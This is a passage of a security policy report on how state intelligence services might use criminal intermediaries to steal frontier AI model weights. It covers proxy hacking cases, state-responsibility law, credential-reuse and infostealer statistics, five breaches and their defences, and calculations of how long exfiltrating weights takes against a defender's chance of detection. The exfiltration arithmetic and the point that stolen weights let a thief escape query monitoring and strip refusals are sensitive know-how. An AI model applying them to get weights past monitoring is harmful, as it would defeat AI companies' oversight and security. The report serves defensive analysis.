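Some services do the hacking themselves and pose as criminals. In June 2026 the security company NCC Group described how MuddyWater, a group it associates with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, had posed as the ransomware gang Chaos. The hackers left extortion notes, opened channels for negotiating with the victim and used a listing on the website where Chaos publishes stolen data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Cyber Espionage* (2026). Because a gang normally controls its own website, the listing may mean that MuddyWater had some arrangement with Chaos rather than just imitating it. Many gangs let outside hackers use their name and software for a share of the takings.

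NCC Group also reported that another Iranian state-backed group had worked with Russian criminals to plant remote-control software on the computers of people it was spying on. Anyone could buy this software on the dark web. As in the Yahoo case, signs of ordinary crime do not rule out an intelligence service's involvement. A security team that treats ransomware as an insurance matter could miss data theft that the ransom note was meant to hide.

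North Korea uses paid helpers to get its people hired. Its computer specialists apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. A helper in the employer's country receives the work laptop and keeps it running there, so that the employee appears to be nearby. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a "laptop farm" of this kind at her home in Arizona, to 102 months in prison. She had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and earn over $17 million.

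In this arrangement, a criminal helper provides an address for skilled workers supplied by the state. The helper doesn't need to understand computers or know who the workers are. Employers issue the workers real passwords, so they don't have to steal any. So far the main purpose has been to earn wages for the North Korean government, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some workers had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it. A worker in a suitable job at an AI company could have authorised access to the weights.

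### Denials and weak points in the evidence

China denies running such operations, and its foreign ministry criticised Italy for extraditing Xu, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*. Russia's consul general in New York, Alexei Markov, complained to the TASS news agency that the United States had ignored the normal channels of legal cooperation and seized Obrezko, a Russian citizen, abroad, according to Slavic Sacramento's *Россиянина экстрадировали из Таиланда в США по делу о хакерских атаках* (2026). That complaint leaves open whether Obrezko did what the FBI alleges. Iran and North Korea have also rejected earlier American accusations of hacking.

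Like the indictment in the Yahoo case, the American indictments are weak evidence because prosecutors may never have to prove them. All twelve people charged in March 2025 were still at large at the time. American prosecutors also concentrate on hackers who work against the United States or its allies.

Some claims sound better supported than they are. For example, the March 2025 announcement and the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* both allege, in almost identical words, that Chinese contractors sell unwanted data to third parties, and news reports then repeated this. Together these sources amount to one allegation, although the charges against Yin and Zhou give some detail to support it.

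On 29 October 2026, a judge in Virginia sentenced the Syrian hacker Ahmad Umar Agha to 42 months in prison for hacking about 47 media companies, charities, businesses and government bodies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Syrian Man Sentenced for Wide-Ranging Hacking Conspiracy* (2026), members of President Bashar al-Assad's inner circle, including the commander of Syria's General Intelligence Directorate, led the conspiracy. The hacking mostly served propaganda, so the case is weak evidence about theft. The conspiracy ended in January 2014, nearly 13 years before the sentencing, and Assad was out of power when Agha was sentenced. If a case over stolen weights took that long, the model would be obsolete before the case ended.

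Leaked documents are useful because their authors were not writing for the public, but nobody knows who chose the files or why. In the days after the i-Soon leak, SentinelLabs' *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024) said it was still undecided whether the documents were authentic. Two i-Soon employees later confirmed to the Associated Press that they were. Genuine documents can still mislead, because a company's brochures list what it hopes to sell, and its employees may exaggerate in chats. The US charges of 2025 agree with the leak, but they may not be fully independent of it, because prosecutors could also read the leaked files.

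Security companies see intrusions that never reach a court. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) explains that these companies usually infer a group's sponsor from signs such as its choice of targets, its timing and the tools it shares with other groups. These signs tend to show that a group's interests match a state's, but seldom show that the state gave it orders. MuddyWater also set out to fake such signs. The companies have a reason to overstate the threat because they sell protection against it, but their technical findings are often specific enough for competitors to check.

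### What a service gains and loses

Political scientists call an outsider who acts for a state a proxy. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), on which Hakmeh and colleagues build, defines the term very broadly, as an actor B that acts for an actor A, and sorts proxies by how closely the state controls them. In delegation, the state closely controls the hackers. In orchestration, it supports hackers who share its aims but does not direct each operation. In sanctioning, it knows what the hackers are doing and chooses not to stop them.

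Deniability is the benefit officials mention most. An FBI official said of Xu that China uses contractors to "obscure its hand". The United States has still publicly blamed the Chinese, Russian and Iranian governments, so the protection is far from complete. Deniability may be more useful in making an accusation slow and hard to prove than in preventing one.

A service also gets more people, and skills it would otherwise have to train or pay for at market rates. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* suggests that the government's growing demands led the services' own officers to divide work with the i-Soon contractors, who took on tasks that might once have seemed low-level. Extra people don't always bring skill, however. The volunteer groups that support Russia in its war on Ukraine would be little help in stealing a model,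 because Hakmeh and colleagues found that they are generally unsophisticated and mostly knock websites offline for a while.

An intelligence service that uses proxies loses some control over its operations. Economists call this a principal–agent problem: the service (the principal) cannot watch everything the proxy (the agent) does, and the proxy has interests of his own. Belan drew attention to himself inside Yahoo with schemes that earned the FSB nothing. American officials describe the Chinese contractors' hacking as largely indiscriminate and say it left many systems open to other attackers. The service can punish a proxy who lives within its reach, but only if it finds out what he did.

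Using outsiders also makes an operation harder to keep secret, because more people know about it and the service doesn't supervise their habits. Conti's chats and i-Soon's files both leaked. Italian police arrested Xu while he was on holiday in Milan. A service could forbid its own officers to take such a trip, but may find it harder to forbid a contractor.

Maurer's scheme works best where a state has a particular group in mind. It fits the Chinese market less well, because a freelancer who steals data before looking for a buyer isn't acting for anyone during the theft. Hakmeh and colleagues face a similar difficulty with Russia. Groups there change their names, break up, and do political and criminal work at the same time, and the study's definition of a proxy includes hackers who are merely "aligned" with a state. A definition that broad is useful for listing threats but much less useful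 for predicting whether an intelligence service could tell a group to hand over a file and keep no copy.

### When a state answers for its hackers

Governments often name the state they believe is behind an intrusion. This is a political act, and they can do it on whatever evidence they choose. Holding that state legally responsible is harder. The rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which a United Nations commission of lawyers completed in 2001. Many of the articles reflect binding customary law.

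Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its intelligence services. If the Yahoo allegations are true, Russia is responsible for Dokuchaev's own intrusions into mailboxes, whatever its relationship with Belan. Article 5 extends responsibility to outsiders if national law authorises them to use government powers, but a secret arrangement with criminals is unlikely to meet that condition.

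Most disputes about proxies concern Article 8, which makes a state responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control". Under that test, money, suggested targets and general support are not enough, and neither is deliberately ignoring what a group does. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised groups in an armed conflict. Some lawyers want a lower threshold for hacking, because hackers can buy their tools cheaply and do not depend on a state for weapons as a rebel army does.

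An intrusion that the MSS ordered from i-Soon would probably meet the test in Article 8 if the victim's government could prove the order, but one that i-Soon carried out on its own initiative, hoping to sell the data, probably would not, even if a ministry later bought it. Under Article 11, a state can become responsible later by acknowledging an act and adopting it as its own, but an intelligence service that bought stolen data in secret is unlikely to do that. Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs does not meet the Article 8 test either.

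The act must also break a rule of international law. Hakmeh and colleagues list state sovereignty and the ban on intervening in another country's affairs among the rules that hacking might break, but governments disagree about how the sovereignty rule applies. Secretly copying a private company's file disrupts no public service and forces no government to do anything, so it does not clearly break either rule. No state making a public accusation of hacking has yet explicitly said that the hacking broke international law. Governments may lack evidence they can publish, and some want to stay free to spy themselves.

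Without proof of state responsibility, a victim's government cannot lawfully take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but are allowed in reply to another state's breach. It can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats and prosecute the hackers. It can also cite a norm, agreed by a UN group of experts in 2015, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for such hacking. Citing the norm doesn't require proof of who gave the orders, but the norm is voluntary.

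These limits matter for AI companies because the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority in AI security. A threat of punishment deters a state less if it expects to be able to blame criminals.

### Whether a service would trust criminals with the weights

A hacker who copies model weights has everything the intelligence service wants. After delivering the file, he could keep a copy, sell it to a second government or publish it. The service could not reliably check that he had deleted his copy. It might therefore pay criminals only for initial access and have its own staff copy the weights.

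Several of the cases suggest that a criminal who steals a model for a state might also sell it to others or keep a copy. Prosecutors say that Chinese contractors sell stolen data to other customers. Williams sold his employer's tools for three years, and an intermediary with access to an AI company could likewise sell each new model to more than one buyer. Jiang expected "something very big" to end his protection. Stealing a frontier model might be big enough, and a criminal who feared that his sponsor would abandon him would have good reason to keep a copy as insurance. The intelligence service would lose much of its advantage if other countries got the same model.

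Services also have the means to divide the work this way. Criminals such as Dragomir already sell entry to networks. In the Yahoo breach, FSB officers allegedly used Belan's access to look up accounts and open mailboxes themselves.

The Yahoo case is also the best evidence against the idea that intelligence services keep outsiders away from their most valuable targets. Prosecutors accuse Belan, not an FSB officer, of copying the database to a computer he controlled, where he could use it for his own schemes. The FSB seems to have accepted that risk. The MSS allegedly relied on a contractor to target COVID-19 research when the subject was a priority for every large government.

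Handing the criminals' access over to intelligence officers has drawbacks. A second team in the victim's network creates more activity for defenders to notice, and the access may stop working before the officers arrive. Officers who copy the file themselves also lose some of the protection that using criminals provides. If investigators identified the officers, Article 4 would cover the theft, and the victim's government would not have to show that the state controlled the people who carried it out.

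The service may also worry less about a leak than this reasoning assumes. A government that wants to catch up with American AI companies benefits from having the model even if others have it too, and a public leak would hurt the company that trained it. Keeping the model from others matters more to a service that wants to use it secretly, for instance to find software flaws before anyone else does. A hacker who lives with his family in the sponsoring country also has a lot to lose by cheating the service.

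A large service with skilled hackers would probably prefer to take the file itself when it has time, and let an intermediary copy it when access seemed likely to be lost. This judgement is based on a handful of cases, most of them untested in court, and none involved a file that was useful only as a whole. A smaller service might have no hackers more skilled than the criminal it hired.

An AI company cannot predict whether the intelligence service will send its own staff to take the weights or leave the criminal to copy them. If the service sends its own staff, they may be far more capable than the person who stole the first login, and an intrusion that looks like ordinary crime in its first week may not stay that way. Defenders have some time before this handover, but they can use it only if they investigate a compromised account fully instead of just resetting its password. If the criminal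 copies the weights, they could also reach buyers whom the sponsoring state never intended to supply.

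## Reused and stolen logins

The threat model begins with a working login. Prosecutors did not explain how Belan got the Yahoo employees' credentials, and an intermediary could get such credentials in several ways. Statistics on "stolen credentials" often combine these methods, although some are more common than others and different defenses stop them.

Attackers exploit credential reuse by trying leaked usernames and passwords in bulk at other sites, which is called credential stuffing. Attackers without leaked logins can guess common passwords, usually by trying a few on many accounts, a method called password spraying. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy the passwords, cookies and tokens saved on an infected computer. An intruder inside one account can also search it for secrets that open others, as Belan did in Yahoo users' mailboxes.

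A long, unique password protects against credential stuffing and password spraying, but not against an infostealer, which can copy a password however strong it is, or an intruder who finds the password in an old email.

### How often people reuse passwords

In *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service*, Wang, Jan and colleagues (2017) gathered 107 collections of passwords that had leaked between 2008 and 2016, and used email addresses to match accounts belonging to the same person. Of the 28.8 million people with at least two passwords in the data, 38 per cent had used exactly the same one at two services. About 21 per cent had altered an old password to make a new one, often by adding a digit or two at the end. The researchers' program guessed 30 per cent of the altered passwords within ten tries.

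These figures probably understate how many people reuse passwords somewhere. For nearly nine in ten people, the data included only two passwords, and 35 per cent of those people had reused one. Among people with four passwords in the data, the share was 79 per cent. But the leaks don't show whether the reused passwords still work anywhere.

Google was able to check whether stolen passwords matched those on its own accounts. Thomas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, collected 1.9 billion leaked usernames and passwords, many of them from criminal forums. About 7 per cent of the people in other companies' leaks had their current Google password exposed, compared with 12 per cent of victims of malware that records typing and 25 per cent of people who had typed a password into a fake login page.

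The differences were much larger among hijacked accounts. People in a leak were about 10 times as likely as a random Google user to have their account hijacked, malware victims about 40 times and phishing victims 400 times. Google also checks a login's location and device, and most of the phishing pages collected the victim's location, which helped the attacker imitate the victim. The usefulness of a stolen password therefore depends partly on how the thief got it.

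Two years later, Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, checked logins as people made them, using a browser extension that compared each username and password with more than 4 billion leaked pairs. In four weeks nearly 670,000 users made 21 million logins, and 1.5 per cent used a leaked pair. The rate was 3.6 to 6.3 per cent on video streaming and adult sites but only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent on financial and government sites, so people seem to take more care where they have more to lose, or the sites force them to. Volunteers who install a security extension are probably more careful than most people, yet only 26 per cent of the warnings led to a new password.

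A study of a single employer would be the most useful kind for an AI company, and the University of Chicago has allowed one. *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks* (Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 450 leaks and 12 large compilations of leaks for credentials that might belong to the holders of 227,976 university usernames. The university keeps a scrambled record of every password since 2002 to stop people from returning to old ones, and its security staff checked the researchers' guesses against that record. Guesses based on reuse matched 12,247 passwords, past or present, and guesses of common passwords matched 1,979. The researchers correctly guessed a password for 32 per cent of the accounts whose university email address appeared in a leak.

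Most of the affected accounts belonged to former students. In July 2022, the security staff found that the guesses matched the current passwords of 2,607 alumni (2.1 per cent) but only 13 employees (about 0.1 per cent). Over the whole period, 3.4 per cent of employees had used a password that the researchers could guess. The university had raised the minimum length from 8 to 12 characters in 2015 and had compared new passwords with known leaks since 2019. Current staff also needed a second check at login, so a correct guess alone would not have given access to their accounts.

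Some attackers used the same leaks soon after they became public. *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (Nisenoff, Golla and Ur, 2023) reports that on 30 September 2019 the university's security staff noticed suspicious activity in 134 accounts whose passwords the researchers later guessed. All 134 appeared in a leak from Chegg, a homework-help company, that had become public only weeks earlier. In a follow-up survey, several people did not remember having a Chegg account. Of 27 respondents whom the university had forced to choose a new password, nine said they had again picked one they used elsewhere.

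The researchers had some advantages over a real attacker, because they started with a complete list of usernames and could make hundreds of guesses without setting off an alarm. But an intelligence service may hold leaked login data that never became public, which would give it an advantage of its own.

The rate of password reuse also depends heavily on the employer's password rules. A study of 22 American universities found that a 15-character minimum deterred 99.98 per cent of users at Indiana University from reusing their password on other sites, Security Magazine reported. At universities with fewer requirements, the reuse rate may have been as high as 40 per cent.

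### Stolen logins in recent breaches

The security company KELA counted 2.86 billion compromised credentials in 2025, according to *KELA Group's State of Cybercrime 2026 Report*. Totals like this are a poor measure of risk because the same credential can appear in many collections, and its owner may have changed it long ago.

Verizon's annual report on data breaches is more useful because it counts break-ins. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For the first time in the report's 19 years, software flaws were a more common way in than stolen credentials. Flaws accounted for 31 per cent of breaches (Verizon, 2026) and credentials for 13 per cent, down from 22 per cent a year earlier. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes part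 of the fall to a change in how Verizon counts.

Those figures understate how much logins matter, because they cover only the first step of each breach. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, according to a summary by Passwork, which sells password managers. An intruder who enters through a software flaw usually still needs somebody's login to reach the data.

Passwords and keys also leak when programmers leave them in code stored on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing software. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with such leaks, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

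Verizon's figures cover only breaches that somebody noticed and its contributors investigated. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that 48 per cent of the breaches in the 2026 edition involved ransomware, so the figures mostly describe ordinary crime. A careful intelligence service that stole data without demanding money might never appear in them.

### The market for stolen AI accounts

Infostealers supply a large criminal market. In November 2026 the security company Hudson Rock described a shop that sells the contents of infected computers, with AI-written notes on who seems to own each machine and where they work. Buyers can search the notes in ordinary language. Prices start at $0.25, according to Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026). The contents of a front-desk computer at a Canadian eye clinic, including 11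 saved passwords and 574 cookies, cost $10. The contents of a computer from a defence contractor's household, which included work logins and the family's bank accounts, cost $9.

Hudson Rock found that malware had infected some of the machines within the previous 24 hours. It did not confirm any sales, and it could not verify the operator's claim to hold data from tens of millions of computers. The notes may also be wrong about who employs a computer's owner. Still, a shop like this would let an intermediary look for employees of a chosen company at very little cost, without infecting any computers.

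Criminals now sell AI accounts as a product in their own right. IBM counted 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in infostealer data from 2025, about as many as the year before (Hurley, 2026, *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*). The number is small beside ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. But IBM could not count people who log in to a chatbot through a Google, Microsoft or Apple account, because the stolen data doesn't show which services those accounts open.

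By the autumn of 2026 some of the thieves were singling out AI desktop applications, which an IBM manager had seen no sign of in February. InternetUA (2026) described two new infostealers that collect login tokens from AI applications, including the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The security company SpyCloud recorded more than 130,000 infections with one of them after August. Programmers are the main users of the coding tools, and they make up a far larger share of the staff at an AI company than of the public.

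In August 2026, a criminal vendor gave away data from 5,871 infected computers to attract customers. Okta (2026), which sells login systems, examined the data and found 561 Anthropic login tokens on 404 of the machines. Of these tokens, 164 had not yet expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI services. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a paid service. Okta states that most of the machines contained AI-related tokens, but this is mainly because it counted Google tokens, which give access to every Google service, not just the AI ones.

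Another security company, SOCRadar, searched 90 days of infostealer data for AI accounts registered with work email addresses. It found them at 482 companies, and 358 of these had a ChatGPT or OpenAI session among the stolen data, according to Infobae's *Cómo evitar que los hackers roben tu cuenta de IA* (2026). Infobae puts this share at about 90 per cent, although 358 out of 482 is 74 per cent. Many of the employees had apparently signed up on their own computers, where their employers could neither see the account nor remove the malware.

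Google's researchers told the Financial Times that sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua. Some sellers promise a replacement if the AI company blocks the account, the researchers said. Victims can lose a lot of money before they notice. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions one unexpected bill of $25,000 and another of nearly $1 million. Some of the demand comes from China, where people often cannot get direct access to American frontier models, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*.

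A stolen customer account lets the buyer ask a model questions, but it doesn't give access to the servers where the company keeps the weights. The company can still monitor the buyer's questions and close the account. An intelligence service that only wants answers can get them this way for a few dollars. It would need the weights to hide its questions, remove the model's refusals or be sure of keeping access.

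### A sum for a company of 2,000 people

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff, that 1 per cent of them (20 people) have a reused password that has leaked and still works, and that 5 per cent of those 20 accounts lack a strong second check at login. On average, one account has both weaknesses (2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1). The chance that there is at least one such account is one minus the chance that there are none, or 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000, which is about 63 per cent.

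Both percentages are assumptions, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Staff with a working leaked password | Share of those without a strong second check | Open accounts on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Indiana's reuse rate) | 5% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1% (Chicago's employees in 2022) | 5% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 1 | 63% |
| 6% (Verizon's median for 2026) | 5% | 6 | 99.8% |

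The last row is probably too pessimistic. Verizon's 6 per cent, which Descope quotes, includes people who merely have the same password as another user. Indiana's rate may be too low, because few companies require 15-character passwords.

The formula assumes that accounts are independent, but real gaps tend to come in groups. For example, a company might have given keys to all its employees and forgotten its contractors. The chance of finding at least one open account would then be lower than the formula gives, but an attacker who found one would probably find several. The formula also covers only a single day. The chance that at least one account is open at some point in a year is higher, because new leaks keep appearing.

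Surveys of the public may not apply to the staff of an AI company. Chicago's alumni were about 20 times as likely as its employees to have a password that the researchers could guess, even though both groups had accounts on the same system. Staff at an AI company are more technical than most people, and their employer can give them password managers and physical keys and refuse any password that has leaked. This evidence suggests that guessable passwords are less common among them than in the studies.

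Other differences make the studies less reassuring. They count passwords, but an engineer at an AI company also has API keys, tokens for coding tools and logins for cloud systems, any of which may be stored in a file on a laptop. A survey of users would also miss the company's many accounts that belong to programs or old tests. Most of the attackers in the studies took whichever accounts they could get into, but a handler who has chosen a company can have an intermediary spend months targeting a few of its staff, including their home computers. A company would learn more by doing this calculation with its own rates, including those for contractors and unattended accounts, than by relying on any published average.

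### Five breaches

In 2012 an intruder logged in to an employee's account at Dropbox, an online file storage company, with a password that the employee had also used at another site. That July, Dropbox said the account contained a document listing users' email addresses. Users had noticed first, because they were getting spam at addresses they had given only to Dropbox. The public did not learn until August 2016 that the intruder had also taken the email addresses and scrambled passwords of more than 68 million users. It remains unclear how the intruder got from the employee's account to the password database.

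In 2020 an American jury convicted Yevgeniy Nikulin, a Russian, of breaking into Dropbox, LinkedIn and a third company. The charges did not accuse any government of directing him. Wang and colleagues cite Dropbox as an example of how one reused password can lead to a much larger breach. Dropbox had scrambled the passwords well enough that Thomas and colleagues recovered none of them in 2017. But Nisenoff and colleagues later used the Dropbox leak to guess 903 passwords at the University of Chicago, and 287 of those were still in use.

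In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft and the US government link to China read US officials' email without needing anyone's password. They had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft used to mark its login tokens as genuine, so they could make valid tokens for whichever mailboxes they wanted. The Yahoo intruders had forged cookies similarly, but they needed a separate secret for each account. Microsoft had created its key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years earlier. A flaw in Microsoft's software let the intruders use the same key to open business and government mailboxes too.

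According to a 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's own security staff noticed the intrusion in mid-June 2023, about a month after it began, because of odd entries in a detailed log that the department paid extra for. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had got the key.

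In November 2023 another group, which Microsoft identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into an old Microsoft test account by trying common passwords across many accounts. The test account had no multifactor authentication. It gave the group control of an old test application that still had wide permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, and the group used those permissions to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered the intrusion about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024. It said the group had accessed a very small percentage of its corporate mailboxes but did not say how much was taken.

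In March 2024 Microsoft added that the group was using secrets from the stolen email to try to enter other systems, and had accessed some of the company's source code. Of the cases here, this one is closest to the path a thief of model weights would have to follow, from an unmonitored account to guarded files. However, the public record mentions no criminals, and the SVR seems to have done the work itself.

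Criminals carried out the largest recent theft that used stolen logins. Starting on 14 April 2024, a group broke into companies' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data service. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, found that in every case it handled the credentials had been stolen from customers, not from a break-in at Snowflake itself, SecurityWeek reported. Infostealer malware had collected most of the credentials, some as early as 2020, and some came from contractors' computers that were also used for personal activities. About 80 per cent of the accounts had previously exposed credentials, according to SecurityWeek.

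Pernet (2024) reported in *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* that the group took data from about 165 organisations. Investigators found stolen records from one victim that same month, according to Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft*. AT&T, another victim, told investors that between 14 and 25 April the thieves copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The copying continued for six days after AT&T learned of the intruders' claims on 19 April.

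Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that Mandiant believed, with moderate confidence, that the group's members were in North America. They wanted money, and the Cloud Security Alliance estimates that they extorted more than $2 million. In 2025, Krebs on Security reported that prosecutors had accused an American soldier linked to the group, whom they had already charged over stolen phone records, of trying to sell stolen data to what he believed was a foreign intelligence service. If the accusation is true, the soldier approached the state rather than being approached by it.

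In the most recent case, Anthropic began signing customers out of Claude in late August 2026 because infostealers had copied their session cookies. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the malware typically arrived with unofficial downloads. One victim traced it to a pirated game. Some users noticed the intrusion when their usage allowance refilled and then ran out overnight. *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the intruders used up paid access and, in one case, used a stolen session to create further access tokens. Anthropic cancelled the sessions, removed saved payment methods and refunded the charges.

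Anthropic blamed an unnamed "bad actor", so the intruder's identity is unknown, though the motive looks criminal. Reports do not give the number of accounts or say how long the thefts had been going on. Nothing suggests that the intruder got from the customers' accounts into Anthropic's own systems.

None of the five cases is known to have involved a state working through criminals. They show that states and criminals can both exploit the same weak logins, which makes the first step of the threat model plausible but doesn't make a partnership between them any more likely.

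### Which defences would have worked

In three of these intrusions, at Dropbox, in Microsoft's test account and at Snowflake's customers, the attackers had only a password. A second check at login, even a code sent to a phone, would probably have kept them out. Stopping people like Baratov requires phishing-resistant login, because a fake login page can collect a code as easily as a password.

Neither kind of check would have helped against the forged Microsoft tokens or the stolen Claude sessions, because the intruders skipped the login, as happened at Yahoo. Okta makes the same point about passkeys, a common form of phishing-resistant login. Changing the password may not remove the intruder either. It made forged cookies useless at Yahoo, but Infobae warns that someone with a stolen AI session can stay logged in afterward. The company has to cancel the stolen session, and the user has to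 remove the malware first, or it will copy the next session.

Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. Some of the tokens that Okta examined were valid for minutes and others for months or years. Criminals can offer data from a computer within 24 hours of infecting it, so even a token that lasts a day may still work by then. Many services also issue a second, longer-lasting token that the browser uses to get new short-lived ones, and an infostealer can copy that too.

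Newer systems tie the token to one device, so a copy doesn't work anywhere else. Google Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support too, and few had done so by September. An intruder who controls the employee's computer can still use the session from there.

The 2023 intruders could make a new token whenever an old one expired, so short token lifetimes would not have stopped them for long. Microsoft could have stopped them by replacing its signing keys regularly and by having its business systems reject a consumer key. Special hardware that signs tokens without ever releasing the key would have made the theft much harder. For an AI company, the equivalent secrets are those its login system uses to confirm the identity of staff. Anyone who holds them can pose as any employee, however careful that employee is.

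Microsoft could have blocked the SVR's way in by removing old accounts or by taking away the test application's permissions. At Snowflake's customers, passwords stolen in 2020 still worked in 2024. Retiring old logins costs less than most security measures, but a company has to know that they exist, and large companies lose track of them. It also does not protect the accounts that current staff use every day.

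The Snowflake customers could also have accepted logins only from known network addresses. SecurityWeek lists the lack of such a restriction among the reasons the attacks succeeded. The restriction blocks stolen passwords and stolen sessions when the thief tries to use them from an unapproved address. It would not stop an intruder operating from an employee's infected laptop, or a North Korean worker whose helper keeps a laptop running at an approved address.

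The email that the SVR stole from Microsoft contained working secrets that people had sent in messages. Companies can search mail and code for passwords and keys and replace any they find, though many seem slow to do it, judging by Verizon's figure of 94 days. An AI company would do better to issue keys that expire within hours, so that any keys a thief finds in last month's messages no longer work.

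All of these measures control who gets in. An employee who decides to sell the weights passes all of them with a valid login, and an attacker with a zero-day may bypass the login altogether. A login system also does not limit how much a person copies once inside. The AT&T thieves kept copying for six days after the company learned of them.

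## Copying a very large file

An intruder who reaches a copy of the weights still has to get it out of the company's systems. The thieves who stole AT&T's phone records spent about eleven days copying them. Copying a model could take hours or months, depending on the file's size and the connection's speed.

### Size and time

The time needed to copy a model is its file size (parameters times bytes per parameter) divided by the transfer rate. Engineers usually give rates in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a 1-terabyte (TB) file, or a trillion bytes, contains 8 trillion bits.

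A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills 1 TB. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second (1 Gbit/s), copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 Mbit/s, a hundredth of that rate, it takes 9.3 days, and at 1 Mbit/s it takes 93 days. The time grows in proportion to the file:

| Model | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
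| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 144 days |
| 1.8 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 3.6 TB | 8 hours | 33 days | 333 days |

The last row is the size that Brown and colleagues assume for a model like GPT-4.

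A transfer at 1 Gbit/s would stand out little inside an AI data centre, where the links between servers commonly carry a hundred times as much. At the outer edge, where answers leave for customers, its visibility depends on what the company sells. Brown and colleagues model a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. By their figures, the service sends out about 3 TB a day, an average of 0.28 Gbit/s, so the theft would more than quadruple the traffic while it lasted. If every user also received one image a day, the average would be about 14 Gbit/s and the theft would add 7 per cent.

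Copying a 1 TB model at 1 Mbit/s would be hard to spot by volume alone, but the thief would have to keep access for three months. Yahoo's intruders had more than two years. Those who read the State Department's email had about a month, enough to copy roughly a third of the model at this rate, and the SVR had about seven weeks inside Microsoft, enough to copy roughly half. Three months is also much of the time that a stolen frontier model is likely to stay ahead of its rivals.

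Brown and colleagues calculate a thief's chance of success from the transfer time, assuming that the defender has the same chance, p, of noticing the theft each day. The chance of finishing a transfer of T days unnoticed is then (1 − p)^T. If p is 5 per cent, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds 62 per cent of the time and one who needs 93 days succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. If p is 0.1 per cent, the value the paper uses, even the 93-day transfer succeeds 91 per cent of the time, so slowing a thief down achieves little when the defender is this unlikely to notice.

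The paper acknowledges that this model does not account for the fact that heavier activity should be easier to notice. The formula makes a two-hour theft look almost certain to succeed, but an alarm on traffic volume might catch it in minutes.

### What an interrupted thief leaves with

Thefts of customer data can also involve very large files, so the size of model weights may protect them less than people often assume. If each of the 500 million records stolen from Yahoo took up 500 bytes, about a paragraph of text, together they would fill 250 gigabytes (GB). At 1,000 bytes each, they would fill half a terabyte, as much as a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter.

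The larger difference is in the value of an incomplete copy. After one day at 10 Mbit/s, a thief has copied 108 GB. That is about 216 million records from the 250 GB database, all usable, but only 11 per cent of the weights of a 1 TB model, and that fraction may be worth almost nothing.

Nobody knows how much of a model a thief needs to copy. RAND thought it unclear whether 1 per cent of the weights would be useful at all, but warned that 25 per cent might be enough to give someone dangerous capabilities. It was concerned about models built from many separate experts, where part of the file might work without the rest. RAND did not measure this, and AMD's experience with Kimi K3, which needed all its experts loaded, is some evidence against it. If a quarter of the weights is enough, the defender of a 1 TB model being copied at 10 Mbit/s has 2.3 days to stop the theft instead of 9.3.

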